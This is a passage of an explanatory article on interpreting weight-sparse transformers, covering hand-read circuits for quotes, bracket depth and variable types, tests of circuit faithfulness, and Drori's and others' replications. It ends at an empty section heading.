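| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the ordinary model seems simpler, but at 95% its circuit is eight times as large as the other model's. Elimadi regards anything below 85% as too incomplete to count as a circuit. Gao and colleagues' 16-fold result avoids this problem because it holds across many targets. Their frontier, however, uses only one target, 0.15, so a stricter target could change the ranking of models that are close together on it.

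The score also covers only 20 simple Python tasks that the researchers chose. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain unexplained. Leo Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits.

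## Reading a circuit by hand: quotes, brackets and variable types

The pruning search produces a list of nodes and weights, but someone still has to work out what they compute. Gao and colleagues did this by hand for three of their 20 tasks, choosing ones whose circuits looked simple. Each took about one researcher-day.

After deleting the useless nodes the search had left in, they described each remaining node in words. To test the descriptions, they used activation patching, which replaces a node's activation with its value on a different prompt. For example, if a node represents the type of quote, giving it the value from a single-quoted prompt should make the model end a double-quoted string with a single quote.

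Readers can repeat the work with OpenAI's released viewer, which shows when each node is active and what happens when it is removed. The quote circuit comes from csp_yolo1, a model with 118 million weights including the zeros. The other two come from csp_yolo2, which has 475 million. OpenAI trained the smaller model earlier and by a somewhat different method, so some of the differences between the circuits may come from differences between the models.

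### Closing a string

The circuit for the quote task has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

The embedding marks an opening single quote on one residual channel and an opening double quote on another. In the first MLP block, two neurons turn these into a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote, and a quote-type signal, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 (counting from 0) then uses the detector as its key and the type signal as its value.

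The table shows the idea with simplified numbers.

| Token | Quote detector (key) | Quote type (value) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | 1 | 1 |
| Opening single quote | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the query at the last token is 5 and the prompt has 10 tokens. The opening quote scores 5 × 1 = 5, and the other nine tokens score 0. The softmax gives the opening quote 148/(148 + 9), or about 94%, of the head's attention. The head's output is 0.94 × 1 = 0.94 for a double quote and −0.94 for a single one. The head writes this to one residual channel, where a positive value favours the closing double quote and a negative one favours the single quote.

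The circuit needs both the detector and the type. If the head used the type as both key and value, an opening single quote would score −5 and the head would ignore it. If it used the detector as both, the output would be 0.94 for both kinds of string.

In this simplified version, a long string weakens the signal, but the output keeps the right sign because tokens other than the opening quote contribute zero. With 256 tokens, the opening quote gets only 37% of the attention.

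In this explanation, the query is the same on every prompt. To test this simplification, Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a constant value across all the pretraining text, which raised the loss by 0.000026. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The constant therefore accounts for most of the query's effect on the loss, even outside the task.

The nodes in the MLP step are two channel reads, two neurons and two channel writes. In the attention step, they are two reads, one write, and the query, key and value channels. Six of the edges are the neurons' weights, two reading and one writing for each neuron. The other three lead into the key, into the value, and from the value to the output. The query needs no edge because it is constant.

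The paper's text numbers the two neurons 985 and 460, but in its diagram those are the residual channels that the neurons write to, and the neurons are numbered 863 and 2790. This difference matters to anyone looking up these nodes in the released files.

Some of the nodes, but not all, keep a single meaning throughout the training text. Gao and colleagues give the head's output as an example. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere, but they say they picked it because it was unusually clean.

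### Counting bracket depth

In the second task, the model must close a Python list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. Because "]," is its own token, a plain "]" is unlikely to mark the end of a row with more rows after it.

The circuit has three steps:

1. **Mark the opening brackets.** The embedding of "[" writes to three residual channels. A value channel in layer 2 adds them up, so it is active at every opening bracket.
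2. **Average over the text so far.** The layer 2 head has queries close to zero and constant keys, so all tokens get about the same score and the same share of attention. Its output is therefore the average of the value channel over all the tokens. It writes this to residual channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues call the list depth.
3. **Apply a threshold.** A head in layer 4 uses the list depth as its query. This model has an attention sink, so the head attends to almost nothing unless the query is large enough. When the query is large, the head writes a positive value that favours "]]".

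Channel 1249 holds the share of tokens that are opening brackets, which works as a measure of nesting depth only when the lists being compared have similar lengths. The size of the channel's value also matters, because it differs outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list.

To see how the threshold behaves, suppose each opening bracket has a value of 1 and every other token has a value of 0. The layer 4 head multiplies the average of these values by 100 to get a score for one token, and the sink acts like an extra token with a fixed score of 9.4. The head's attention to the real token is e^score / (e^score + e^9.4).

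| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Attention past the sink | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 4% | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 16 | 0.125 | 96% | ]] |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 32 | 0.063 | 4% | ] (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment containing "[" | 2 | 18 | 0.111 | 85% | ]] (wrong) |

When the average doubles from 0.063 to 0.125, the head goes from almost no attention to almost full attention, so it works as a threshold.

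### Two failures predicted from the circuit

The last two rows of the table are mistakes we would expect the circuit to make, and Gao and colleagues found both in the unpruned model. When they placed a comment ending in a stray "[" above a flat list, the model closed the list with "]]". The circuit as described subtracts nothing for a closing bracket, so a finished list earlier in the file should also raise the average, but they report only the test with an unmatched bracket.

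For the other test, Gao and colleagues made nested lists longer, up to about 70 elements. The activation of channel 1249 fell as the number of tokens grew, and on longer lists the model stopped answering "]]". They call this context dilution. The model's errors closely followed the channel's activation, which is good evidence that the average causes them.

These predictions test the explanation better than another correctly closed list would. Many rules could produce the right answer on the task's own prompts, but few would also fail when a comment contains a bracket. However, both tests change the same quantity, the average, so they give less information about whether the later steps of the explanation are right.

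The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability, so the weakness doesn't come only from weight sparsity. The dense models may take an average in the same way, but other mechanisms could also get worse as lists get longer.

Attention dilution is unlikely to explain every difficulty larger models have with lists. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven dense chat models identical prompts asking how many items a list contained. Two models often changed an odd count to a nearby even number, while Llama tended to undercount. If dilution were the only cause, the models should have failed in roughly the same way. Counting items is a different task from closing a list, so this doesn't contradict the result on brackets.

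Dense models can also fail when brackets are deeply nested. *Failure by Interference* (2025) tested how well models close parentheses. GPT-2 Small was always right when it needed one or two closing parentheses, right 49% of the time with three, and never right with four. The paper attributes such errors to faulty mechanisms that outweigh sound ones. This suggests that a dense model may have several ways of closing brackets, while the circuit above has one.

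### Removing and rescaling nodes

Gao and colleagues produced the short form of the bracket circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, by editing the result of the pruning search. They removed some parts that seemed redundant and strengthened the remaining ones to make up for them. The search can't strengthen parts because it only switches nodes on or off.

Gao and colleagues rescaled two activations, the first of which was the list depth. Attention in layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, and its output rises and falls with that of layer 2, both on the task and across the pretraining text. Layer 3 has one head that does essentially the same averaging and another that copies the layer 2 result. They removed layer 3 from the circuit and scaled up the layer 2 output.

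The second was the layer 4 output that favours "]]". In the full circuit, this output passes through the last MLP block before it affects the prediction. Removing that block made the circuit perform worse, but directly scaling the layer 4 output restored its performance.

Rescaling can hide superposition, which makes an explanation look cleaner than the model is. Suppose layer 2 adds 0.1 to a channel when the code is inside a nested list, and layer 3 adds another 0.2. Multiplying the layer 2 output by three gives the same total, so layer 3 looks redundant. But suppose layer 3 also adds 0.3 to the channel inside a dictionary, so the channel carries two concepts. If the task's prompts contain no dictionaries, the circuit still works on them without layer 3, but the explanation omits the second concept.

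Gao and colleagues checked whether the removed parts carried a second concept by replacing them with a linear function of the parts they kept and measuring the loss on ordinary pretraining text. If the removed parts did carry one, the loss should be much higher after the replacement.

| Part replaced | Rise in loss if set to zero | Rise in loss with the linear replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 output to channel 1249 | 0.004 | 0.0007 |
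| Last MLP block's output | 0.000269 | 0.000058 |

The replacement recovered about 80% of the loss in both cases. Gao and colleagues reasonably conclude that the parts are probably redundant, though the remaining 20% could include some other function. Anyone who rescales nodes in another circuit should run the same check on general text, because the task's prompts alone can't reveal a second concept.

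Rescaling can also be unintentional. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* found that pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation step magnifies what remains. A few nodes with a weak effect in the full model can then have a strong effect in the pruned one. When the researcher held the normalisation at its original scale, reaching the same loss took much larger circuits.

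### Tracking the type of a variable

The third circuit chooses between ".add" and "+=" for a variable named "current", which starts as either an empty set or an empty string.

One attention step would have trouble doing this. The last token is "current", and the information it needs is on the token for the empty set or string. That token doesn't say which variable it belongs to, so a head searching for "current" would have nothing to match. The model appears to solve this with two heads:

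1. At the definition, a head in layer 4 that attends to recent tokens copies the embedding of "current" onto the token for the empty set or string. That token now carries both a type and a name.
2. When "current" appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query and finds the token labelled with the same name through its key. It copies the type from there to the last token, and the model chooses ".add" or "+=".

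The induction circuit described in the first section has the same form, with one head attaching a label to a token and another searching for that label. Some key channels in these models also grow steadily through the text, so a head that uses them gives recent tokens higher scores. These channels are another case where a node's meaning depends on how strongly it activates.

The explanation of this circuit is less complete than those of the other two. Gao and colleagues call it "partially interpretable" and say only that they believe the model uses this algorithm. They list four channels that act as queries and keys and three that act as values, but don't describe what each one does. OpenAI says that such partial explanations can still predict the model's behaviour, but the paper has no test of this circuit comparable to the long lists and the stray bracket.

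The task is also an easy version of the problem, since the variable always has the same name. Another of the 20 tasks changes the name from prompt to prompt, which is closer to what a programmer means by tracking a variable.

### Reading a circuit without choosing a task

All three explanations started from a task, which determined what the pruning search kept. The search removed most of the model before anyone tried to read it. Gao and colleagues would eventually like to do without pruning and find circuits by following a node's connections through the whole model. To see how realistic that is, they counted all the edges joining each circuit's main parts to the rest of the network.

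| Circuit | Parts counted | Edges to the rest of the model | Average per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41 | 10 |
| Brackets | 6 channels | 283 | 47 |
| Brackets, parts left out of the short explanation | 11 attention channels and 48 neurons | 1,217 | 21 |
| Variable type | 7 attention channels | 100 | 14 |

The quote circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges. A person who started from the quote detector without knowing the task would have to examine and rule out the other 32, which is tedious but possible. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without data from the task.

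They are less hopeful about the bracket and variable circuits. The bracket circuit has 1,500 edges with the omitted parts included, and they think it would be difficult to trace without the task. They say the same, a little more cautiously, about the variable circuit. The number of paths to trace also grows quickly with distance. If every node has 10 edges, there are about 100 two-step paths from each node, and with 47 edges there are about 2,200.

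An edge count also treats each weight as one thing to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* notes that a weight can take part in many circuits, and reports that the function of some weights in the string-closing circuit depends on earlier text. Understanding all 41 edges could therefore require more than 41 explanations. Gao and colleagues picked these three circuits because they seemed simple, so the circuits for the other 17 tasks are probably harder to trace.

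## Checking that the circuit is the one the model uses

A circuit's faithfulness is the degree to which the full model actually uses it. Gao and colleagues' explanation of the bracket circuit is convincing mainly because they used it to predict mistakes that the unpruned model then made. The evidence for most circuits is weaker. Usually it shows only that the nodes left after a search has removed the rest can perform the task alone, and the full model may perform the task differently.

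### Five checks, from weakest to strictest

| Check | What the researcher does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Removes everything except the circuit | The circuit can perform the task |
| Necessity | Removes only the circuit | The rest of the model can't perform the task without it |
| New inputs | Runs the circuit and the full model on prompts unlike those used in the search | Both follow the same rule on those prompts |
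| Node roles | Compares each node's activations in the pruned and full models | Descriptions of the nodes also apply to the full model |
| Causal scrubbing | Swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent, and replaces those it treats as irrelevant | The explanation covers everything that affects the task |

Researchers often score sufficiency and necessity with one formula, as Arora and colleagues do:

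score = (result after removing some nodes − result with all nodes removed) ÷ (full model's result − result with all nodes removed)

The result can be measured as the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. If the gap is 3 in the full model and 0.5 with every node removed, a circuit that gives a gap of 2.5 on its own scores 0.8 for sufficiency, where 1 is perfect. If the same model without the circuit gives a gap of 1, the necessity score is 0.2, where 0 is perfect. Arora and colleagues call the sufficiency score "faithfulness", so a paper that reports high faithfulness may have checked only sufficiency, the weakest test. Nainani, for example, took a circuit's performance on the task as evidence that it implements the network's algorithm.

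A circuit can be sufficient to produce the model's answer without being necessary for it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits for 16 prompts from a model trained on children's stories. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the circuits gave the right token at least 95% of the probability it had in the full model. Removing the circuit cut the token's probability to a fifth or less for only 11 of them. For some prompts, much of the probability remained, so other neurons must have supported the same answer.

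These scores need a baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. But a random set of edges rarely connects the input to the output, so this test is easy to pass.

The scores also depend on how researchers remove nodes. Setting a node to zero is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Researchers can also replace the node's value with its average, its value on a different prompt, or the constant that gives the model the lowest loss. The post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* explains that this choice determines which task the circuit has to perform. Gao and colleagues found that swapping in values from the paired prompt made good scores much easier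 to get, but the resulting circuits left out necessary nodes. In the task where the variable's name changes from pair to pair, both prompts in a pair use the same name, so swapping activations between them leaves the name intact and the test doesn't check the part of the circuit that copies it.

Causal scrubbing, introduced in 2022, has two requirements. If an explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping them must not affect performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's activation with any value it takes on the training text must not affect performance either. The second requirement is stricter than mean ablation. For example, if a node is −1 on half of all texts and +1 on the other half, its mean is 0, and a circuit may work well with the node fixed at 0 but fail when it is −1 or +1.

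### How OpenAI's circuits do on these checks

Gao and colleagues' circuits pass the sufficiency and necessity checks under mean ablation. The best evidence on new inputs is the two failures predicted from the bracket circuit. Some nodes, but not all, keep the same meaning across the pretraining text. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not fully satisfy causal scrubbing.

To test whether equivalent values are interchangeable, they restricted every node in a circuit to a low value and a high value, which they call binarising it, and replaced each activation with the closer of the two. If a node only indicates whether a concept is present, its exact strength shouldn't matter. To choose the starting values, the procedure tries cutoffs at a quarter, a half and three quarters of each node's observed range, averages the activations on each side, and keeps the cutoff that harms performance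 least. It then gradually changes the nodes from continuous to two-valued during further training.

The rise in task loss reported earlier, from 0.15 to between about 0.25 and 0.5, means the probability of the right answer fell from 86% to between about 78% and 61%. Performance on some tasks held up after the change, but many explanations have to account for how strongly nodes activate as well as when. An explanation that fails this test can still be right. For example, the list-depth channel in the bracket circuit needs three values, but a person can understand it.

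In early experiments, replacing irrelevant nodes with random values from the pretraining text was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation, which replaces them with their averages. Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is still not so bad. It can push a model into states it never normally reaches, but they expect this to harm performance much more often than help it, so mean ablation should rarely make a circuit look better than it is.

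This argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance. But the pruning search selects nodes to lower the loss, so it can find the rare cases in which an unnatural state helps.

### Drori's replication

Jacob Drori's replication on short stories, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, provides the best evidence that the search does find such cases. Drori trained four two-layer models, one dense and three weight-sparse, on 2 billion tokens each. In the first task, the models had to choose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach,". In the second, a simplified form of IOI, they had to complete "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "her". In the third, they had to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. Most of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, though the advantage was weaker on the third task. This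 comparison is rough because Drori did not match the models' numbers of nonzero weights, which ranged from 0.5 million to 1.4 million. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four other results suggest that they did not show how the full models worked.

Drori first changed the pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No sensible model would continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is". Yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, so it gave the nonsense answer a probability of more than 95%. The real task took only about 10 nodes, which is some reassurance, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for a behaviour the model does not have.

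Zhang found something similar in vision transformers. Circuits trained to recognise one class of image as another reached 92.9% accuracy on new images with 19% of the dense model's nodes. When Zhang assigned labels at random, accuracy stayed near chance, at 52.5%. The search therefore seems to work only with distinctions the model already makes, such as the gender of a name, but it can connect them to answers the model would never give.

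Drori's second result concerns an attention head that, in the full model, attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit used the same head but had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its value nodes were strongly active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere, so their average over the whole prompt mostly reflected the name. A person reading this circuit would conclude that the model averages over the prompt, when the head actually attends strongly to the name.

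Nodes could also change their meaning after pruning. In the pruned model, one node in a question-mark circuit was negative on questions and close to zero otherwise, so it looked like a question detector. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question. Similarly, at the last token, a node in a pruned IOI circuit indicated the gender of the first name, but in the full model its activation there did not depend on that name.

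In a third, less serious example, one node was negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the full model. In both models its value was higher for male names than for female ones, so pruning may only have shifted it by a constant.

Repeating the search gave the most serious result. Drori's IOI prompts for pruning always had one male and one female name, so two different rules gave the right answer. One rule chooses the pronoun that matches the first name's gender, and the other chooses the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender.

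| Prompt | Right answer | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | him | her |

The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on prompts where the names had opposite genders and 81% where they had the same gender, so it must mostly match the first name. Drori ran the search for a circuit 100 times, varying the random start and the order of the data, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so they had implemented the wrong rule. Adding same-gender prompts to the search would exclude this rule, but researchers can only exclude wrong rules this way if they have thought of them.

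### Why the search finds the wrong circuit

One cause is that the effects of removed nodes can cancel out. Suppose the search removes five nodes, and removing each one alone would change the gap between the right and wrong logits by +3, −2, +1, −4 and +2. If the effects add up, removing all five changes nothing, so the circuit looks complete even though it leaves out five nodes that matter to the full model. Removing only the two nodes with negative effects would lower the gap by 6. One commenter on Drori's post argues that in a large network, a search can get almost any result from very few nodes by choosing removals whose effects cancel in the right way.

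Normalisation is another cause, because the model divides the residual stream by its typical size, which pruning reduces. Suppose a channel that favours the right answer has a value of 0.2, and the typical size of the stream is 2 in the full model and 0.4 after pruning. Pruning then raises the channel's normalised value fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5. A circuit can therefore keep only a few of the nodes that favour the right answer, and normalisation can make up for the missing ones.

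Other methods of finding circuits can also match a model's outputs while misrepresenting its computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test on a small model whose algorithm was known. The transcoders could represent a calculation with several steps as a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same outputs.

### Remedies and their results

Drori set removed nodes to zero, and now thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have been about ten times as large on the simplest pronoun task. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation throughout, so Drori's four results do not apply directly to their circuits. However, averages can also cancel out, and mean ablation still lets normalisation rescale the stream. Another reply reported that zero ablation generally gave larger circuits than mean ablation in its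 author's experiments, so the effect on size may depend on the model.

Freezing normalisation prevents the rescaling directly. The researcher runs the full model on the same prompts, records the number each normalisation step divides by, and uses these numbers in the pruned model. The larger circuits this produced did better on same-gender prompts in Drori's model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the one with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suggests that luck may have played a part, because all 100 runs for a model and task used the same tuned search settings.

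Zhang also had trouble with exact freezing. Removing nodes sometimes made a token's activations much larger than in the full model, and dividing them by the full model's divisor caused numerical overflow. In three vision transformers, nine searches ended with no nodes. Zhang's solution was to use the larger of the full model's divisor and the pruned model's, which avoids the overflow and prevents weak signals from being amplified.

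The remedy for cancellation is to remove only some of the nodes outside the circuit. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) require that every set of parts containing the important ones be enough to reproduce the model's output. In the example with five nodes, the circuit would have to work whichever of them were present. Testing every combination is impossible, so they sample in two ways, by removing random amounts of the unimportant parts and by using gradients to find the removals that do the most damage.

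A decomposition can pass a test that removes parts at random and still fail one that searches for the most damaging removals. The researchers found this when they tested a method that splits a dense language model's weights into simple parts. Random removal raised the prediction error only from 2.71 to 2.84. Adversarial removal was much more damaging. The researchers measured how far it moved the predictions from the original model's, where 0 means no change, and got 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160.

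Bushnaq and colleagues do not think that complete robustness is necessarily desirable. One reason, given in the reply that described cancellation, is that an adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The reply recommends making the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of prompts, so that it can't tailor them to each prompt. According to the reply, this should also make freezing normalisation unnecessary, but it reports no results for weight-sparse circuits.

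Measuring each node's importance separately seems less useful. Drori listed the 20 or so nodes whose removal hurt the full model most and counted how many were in the circuit. Every circuit left out many of them, but the missing nodes were often active on most tokens and had no clear meaning. Drori suspects that they only keep activations in their normal range, as a constant would, and doubts that a faithful explanation has to include them.

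### Repeating the size comparison

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is promising. As a next step, Drori suggests choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and checking whether weight-sparse models still have smaller circuits.

Zhang did much of this for vision transformers that were pruned after training. Besides limiting normalisation, Zhang trained circuits to reproduce the model's decisions instead of the correct labels. Circuits trained on labels could outperform the model they came from. In one heavily pruned model, such circuits separated their class from the others with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the model itself, so they can't have been an accurate account of it. Before comparing circuits, Zhang also trimmed them so that they agreed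 equally well with their models.

Under these conditions, the pruned models' circuits had slightly more nodes than the dense model's. The limit on normalisation affected this result. In a test on 20 classes with the limit, circuits in a model with 70% of its weights removed were larger than the dense model's by 0.77% of all nodes. Without the limit, they were 0.18% smaller, which is within the margin of error.

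These stricter circuits seem to contain what the full model relies on. Zhang removed 70% of the dense model's weights without further training, which damaged its accuracy on some classes more than others. Summed over the 100 classes, restoring the removed weights inside a class's circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class's predictions. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42%.

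Zhang did not test models trained with sparse weights from scratch, and nobody seems to have repeated Gao and colleagues' 16-fold comparison using frozen normalisation or adversarial removals. A stricter test could raise or lower the ratio, because rescaling doesn't help all models equally. When Zhang froze normalisation in circuits trained on labels, the dense model's circuits lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy and the most heavily pruned model's circuits lost 11.3.

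### A checklist for a new circuit

1. Report how removed nodes were set, including the text behind any averages, and repeat the main result with another method.
2. Score the circuit on prompts that the search did not use. Include some on which a plausible wrong rule gives a different answer.
3. Compare the circuit's answers with the full model's, including its mistakes. Be suspicious of a circuit that does better than the model.
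4. Remove only the circuit from the full model, and compare the damage with that from random sets of the same size.
5. Run the same search on a nonsense version of the task, and report both circuit sizes.
6. Plot every node's activations in the full and pruned models on the same prompts before describing what it does.
7. Prevent normalisation from amplifying signals beyond their strength in the full model, then measure the loss again.
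8. Put back random subsets of the removed nodes, then subsets chosen to do the most damage. State how long the search for the worst subset ran.
9. Repeat the search with several random starts. Two of Zhang's searches with the same data order gave circuits of similar size that had only 65% of their combined nodes in common, so a single run is weak evidence that any particular node matters.

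## Explaining single weights without choosing a task first

Researchers found all the circuits described so far by first choosing a task. A weight in the quote circuit may do something else in text without quotes, and neither the pruning search nor the checks on its result would reveal this. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim instead take one nonzero weight at a time, find the places in ordinary text where it matters, and test whether a short rule can predict those places.

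### From a weight to a rule

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a body of text twice, once normally and once with the weight set to zero.
2. At each token, measure how much the prediction of the next token changed. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.
3. Rank the tokens by this change and keep the top ones that together account for 90% of the total.
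4. Show these tokens, with eight tokens of context on each side, to a language model. Ask it for a short description and a Python function that returns true where the weight should matter and false elsewhere.
5. Collect 100 such functions, score each one, and keep the best.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to write the rules. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the best rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". They posted examples on a website, Weightpedia. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe it in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* as a reference for interpreting the model's individual weights.

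### Scoring a rule

A language model can write a plausible rule for almost any set of examples, so each rule has to pass a causal test. The researchers keep the weight at zero everywhere except where the rule holds, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. Then they do the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule does not hold. This takes four measurements of the average prediction error:

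- L_full is the loss of the unchanged model.
- L_zero is the loss with the weight at zero everywhere.
- L_rule is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule holds.
- L_rest is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule does not hold.

The scores are

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) ÷ (L_zero − L_full)

inverse = 1 − (L_rest − L_full) ÷ (L_zero − L_full)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

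A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a weight as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds for at least one token but no more than half of all tokens.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the model's average loss on it is 2.300. Setting one weight to zero adds 10 to the total loss, which raises the average to 2.310. Nine of those 10 units come from the 40 tokens that are numbers, including four from the one-digit numbers. The weight has no effect at commas, which make up 5% of the text.

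| Rule | Tokens where it holds | L_rule | L_rest | Recovery | Inverse | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token is a number | 4% | 2.301 | 2.309 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Pass |
| The token is a one-digit number | 1% | 2.306 | 2.304 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fail, too narrow |
| The token is not a comma | 95% | 2.300 | 2.310 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fail, too broad |

The third rule scores perfectly but is nearly useless, so the method needs the cap. The cap also limits what a rule can score by luck. A rule that holds at random on a share p of the tokens recovers about that share of the loss, so it scores about p, and the cap keeps p at or below 0.5.

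Recovery and inverse add up to 1 in every row, as they must if zeroing the weight at one token affects only the prediction made there. Attention can carry the effect to later tokens, but the sum stays close to 1 in the examples with published scores. So in practice the combined score is almost the same as recovery, and it is mainly the cap that excludes broad rules.

The score has a weakness when a weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Suppose the weight above lowers the loss by 10 units at numbers but raises it by 8 units elsewhere. Zeroing it raises the average loss only to 2.302. Restoring it at numbers alone gives 2.292, lower than the original model's loss, so recovery is 5. The rule passes easily even though it misses every token where the weight does harm. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat a recovery above 1 as unreliable when a weight's total effect is very small, but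 one of their strongest examples has a recovery of 1.22.

Single weights seem to commonly have mixed effects, at least in dense models. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson found that a single virtual weight in a one-layer transformer typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others. They needed a great deal of text to tell whether its average effect was good or bad.

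### Results on new text

The best of 100 rules may fit chance patterns in the text it came from. To guard against this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim split each body of text into 12 slices. They wrote and chose the rules on one slice and scored them again on another. They used the remaining ten slices for a stricter test. A weight passes this test only if its average score is at least 0.75 and reliably above the score expected for a weight with no valid rule. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed each test.

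| Model | Same text | One new slice | Ten new slices (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter test cut the rate for OpenAI's model by more than half, but it removed nearly all the dense models' apparent successes. In the sparse models, about 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from one slice of text to another, compared with 47% in Pythia. About half of the variation in Pythia's scores therefore depended on which text the researchers used.

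Published summaries of this work give different ranges. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. Those figures match the test on one new slice. The July abstract gives 12% to 31%, which matches none of the columns. The robust rates are the safest to quote.

The sparse and dense story models, both from Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, differ in size. The dense one has 1.4 million weights, and the sparse one appears to have 0.5 million nonzero weights spread over eight times as many channels. Some of the difference in rates could therefore come from width or the number of weights. The other two models also differ in training text, since one was trained on Python and the other on a broad mixture of text.

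OpenAI has not released the Python text it trained the model on, so the researchers used a public collection called CodeParrot. This may have made some weights look harder to explain than they are. When Lin and colleagues built pages showing what activates each neuron in the same model, they found that existing Python datasets contained comments, names and strings unlike its training text, and the neurons looked uninterpretable until the team simplified the data.

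### Where the interpretable weights are

The weights with the largest effect on the loss were the easiest to explain. Zeroing a single weight changed the average loss by anywhere from less than 0.000001 to more than 0.001. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with an effect of at least 0.0001 passed the robust test. Dense models had very few weights with effects that large, and the Pythia sample had none. The smallest effects can't be measured reliably, so a rule for one of those weights can score well or badly by chance.

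The method therefore can't fully separate two causes of the gap between sparse and dense models. Sparse weights may have clearer functions, but each one also has a larger effect on the model's predictions, which makes its function easier to detect. If a dense model spreads a function over hundreds of weights, zeroing any one of them barely changes the predictions, even if the function is simple.

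A sparse weight is also easier to describe because it has no effect on any token where the channel it reads is zero. If that channel is active only on a few kinds of token, the weight can matter only on those.

### Neurons with several kinds of input

One neuron in OpenAI's model is active mostly on numbers, so a researcher who looked only at its activations would call it a digit detector. It has nine nonzero reading weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim obtained a separate rule for each. Some rules pick out one-digit numbers, others two-digit or three-digit numbers, and others numbers in general. The neuron seems to combine several narrower detectors into one signal. Some of the rules are less trustworthy than others because their weights change the average loss by less than 0.00001.

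A neuron in the sparse story model shows a more complicated arrangement. Its activation is highest on speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced", and lowest on "is" and "are". It has 86 nonzero reading weights, but 66 of them had effects too small to measure. The other 20 fell into five groups:

- Six weights raise the activation on speech verbs, including "said" and "shouted".
- Three lower it on words such as "thought", "believed" and "understood".
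- One lowers it on "would" and "could".
- Seven respond to commas and full stops between clauses.
- Three respond to narrower patterns, such as the word "as".

The punctuation weights help explain the low activation on "is" and "are", which in these stories often come one or two tokens after a comma or full stop. Someone looking only at the neuron's activations would see the total but not the separate contributions that raise and lower it. Some of these 20 weights fell below the 0.75 threshold. The rule for "would" and "could" had a recovery of only 0.27, and the researchers assigned it a role partly because it fitted with the weights around it.

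### What the rules leave out

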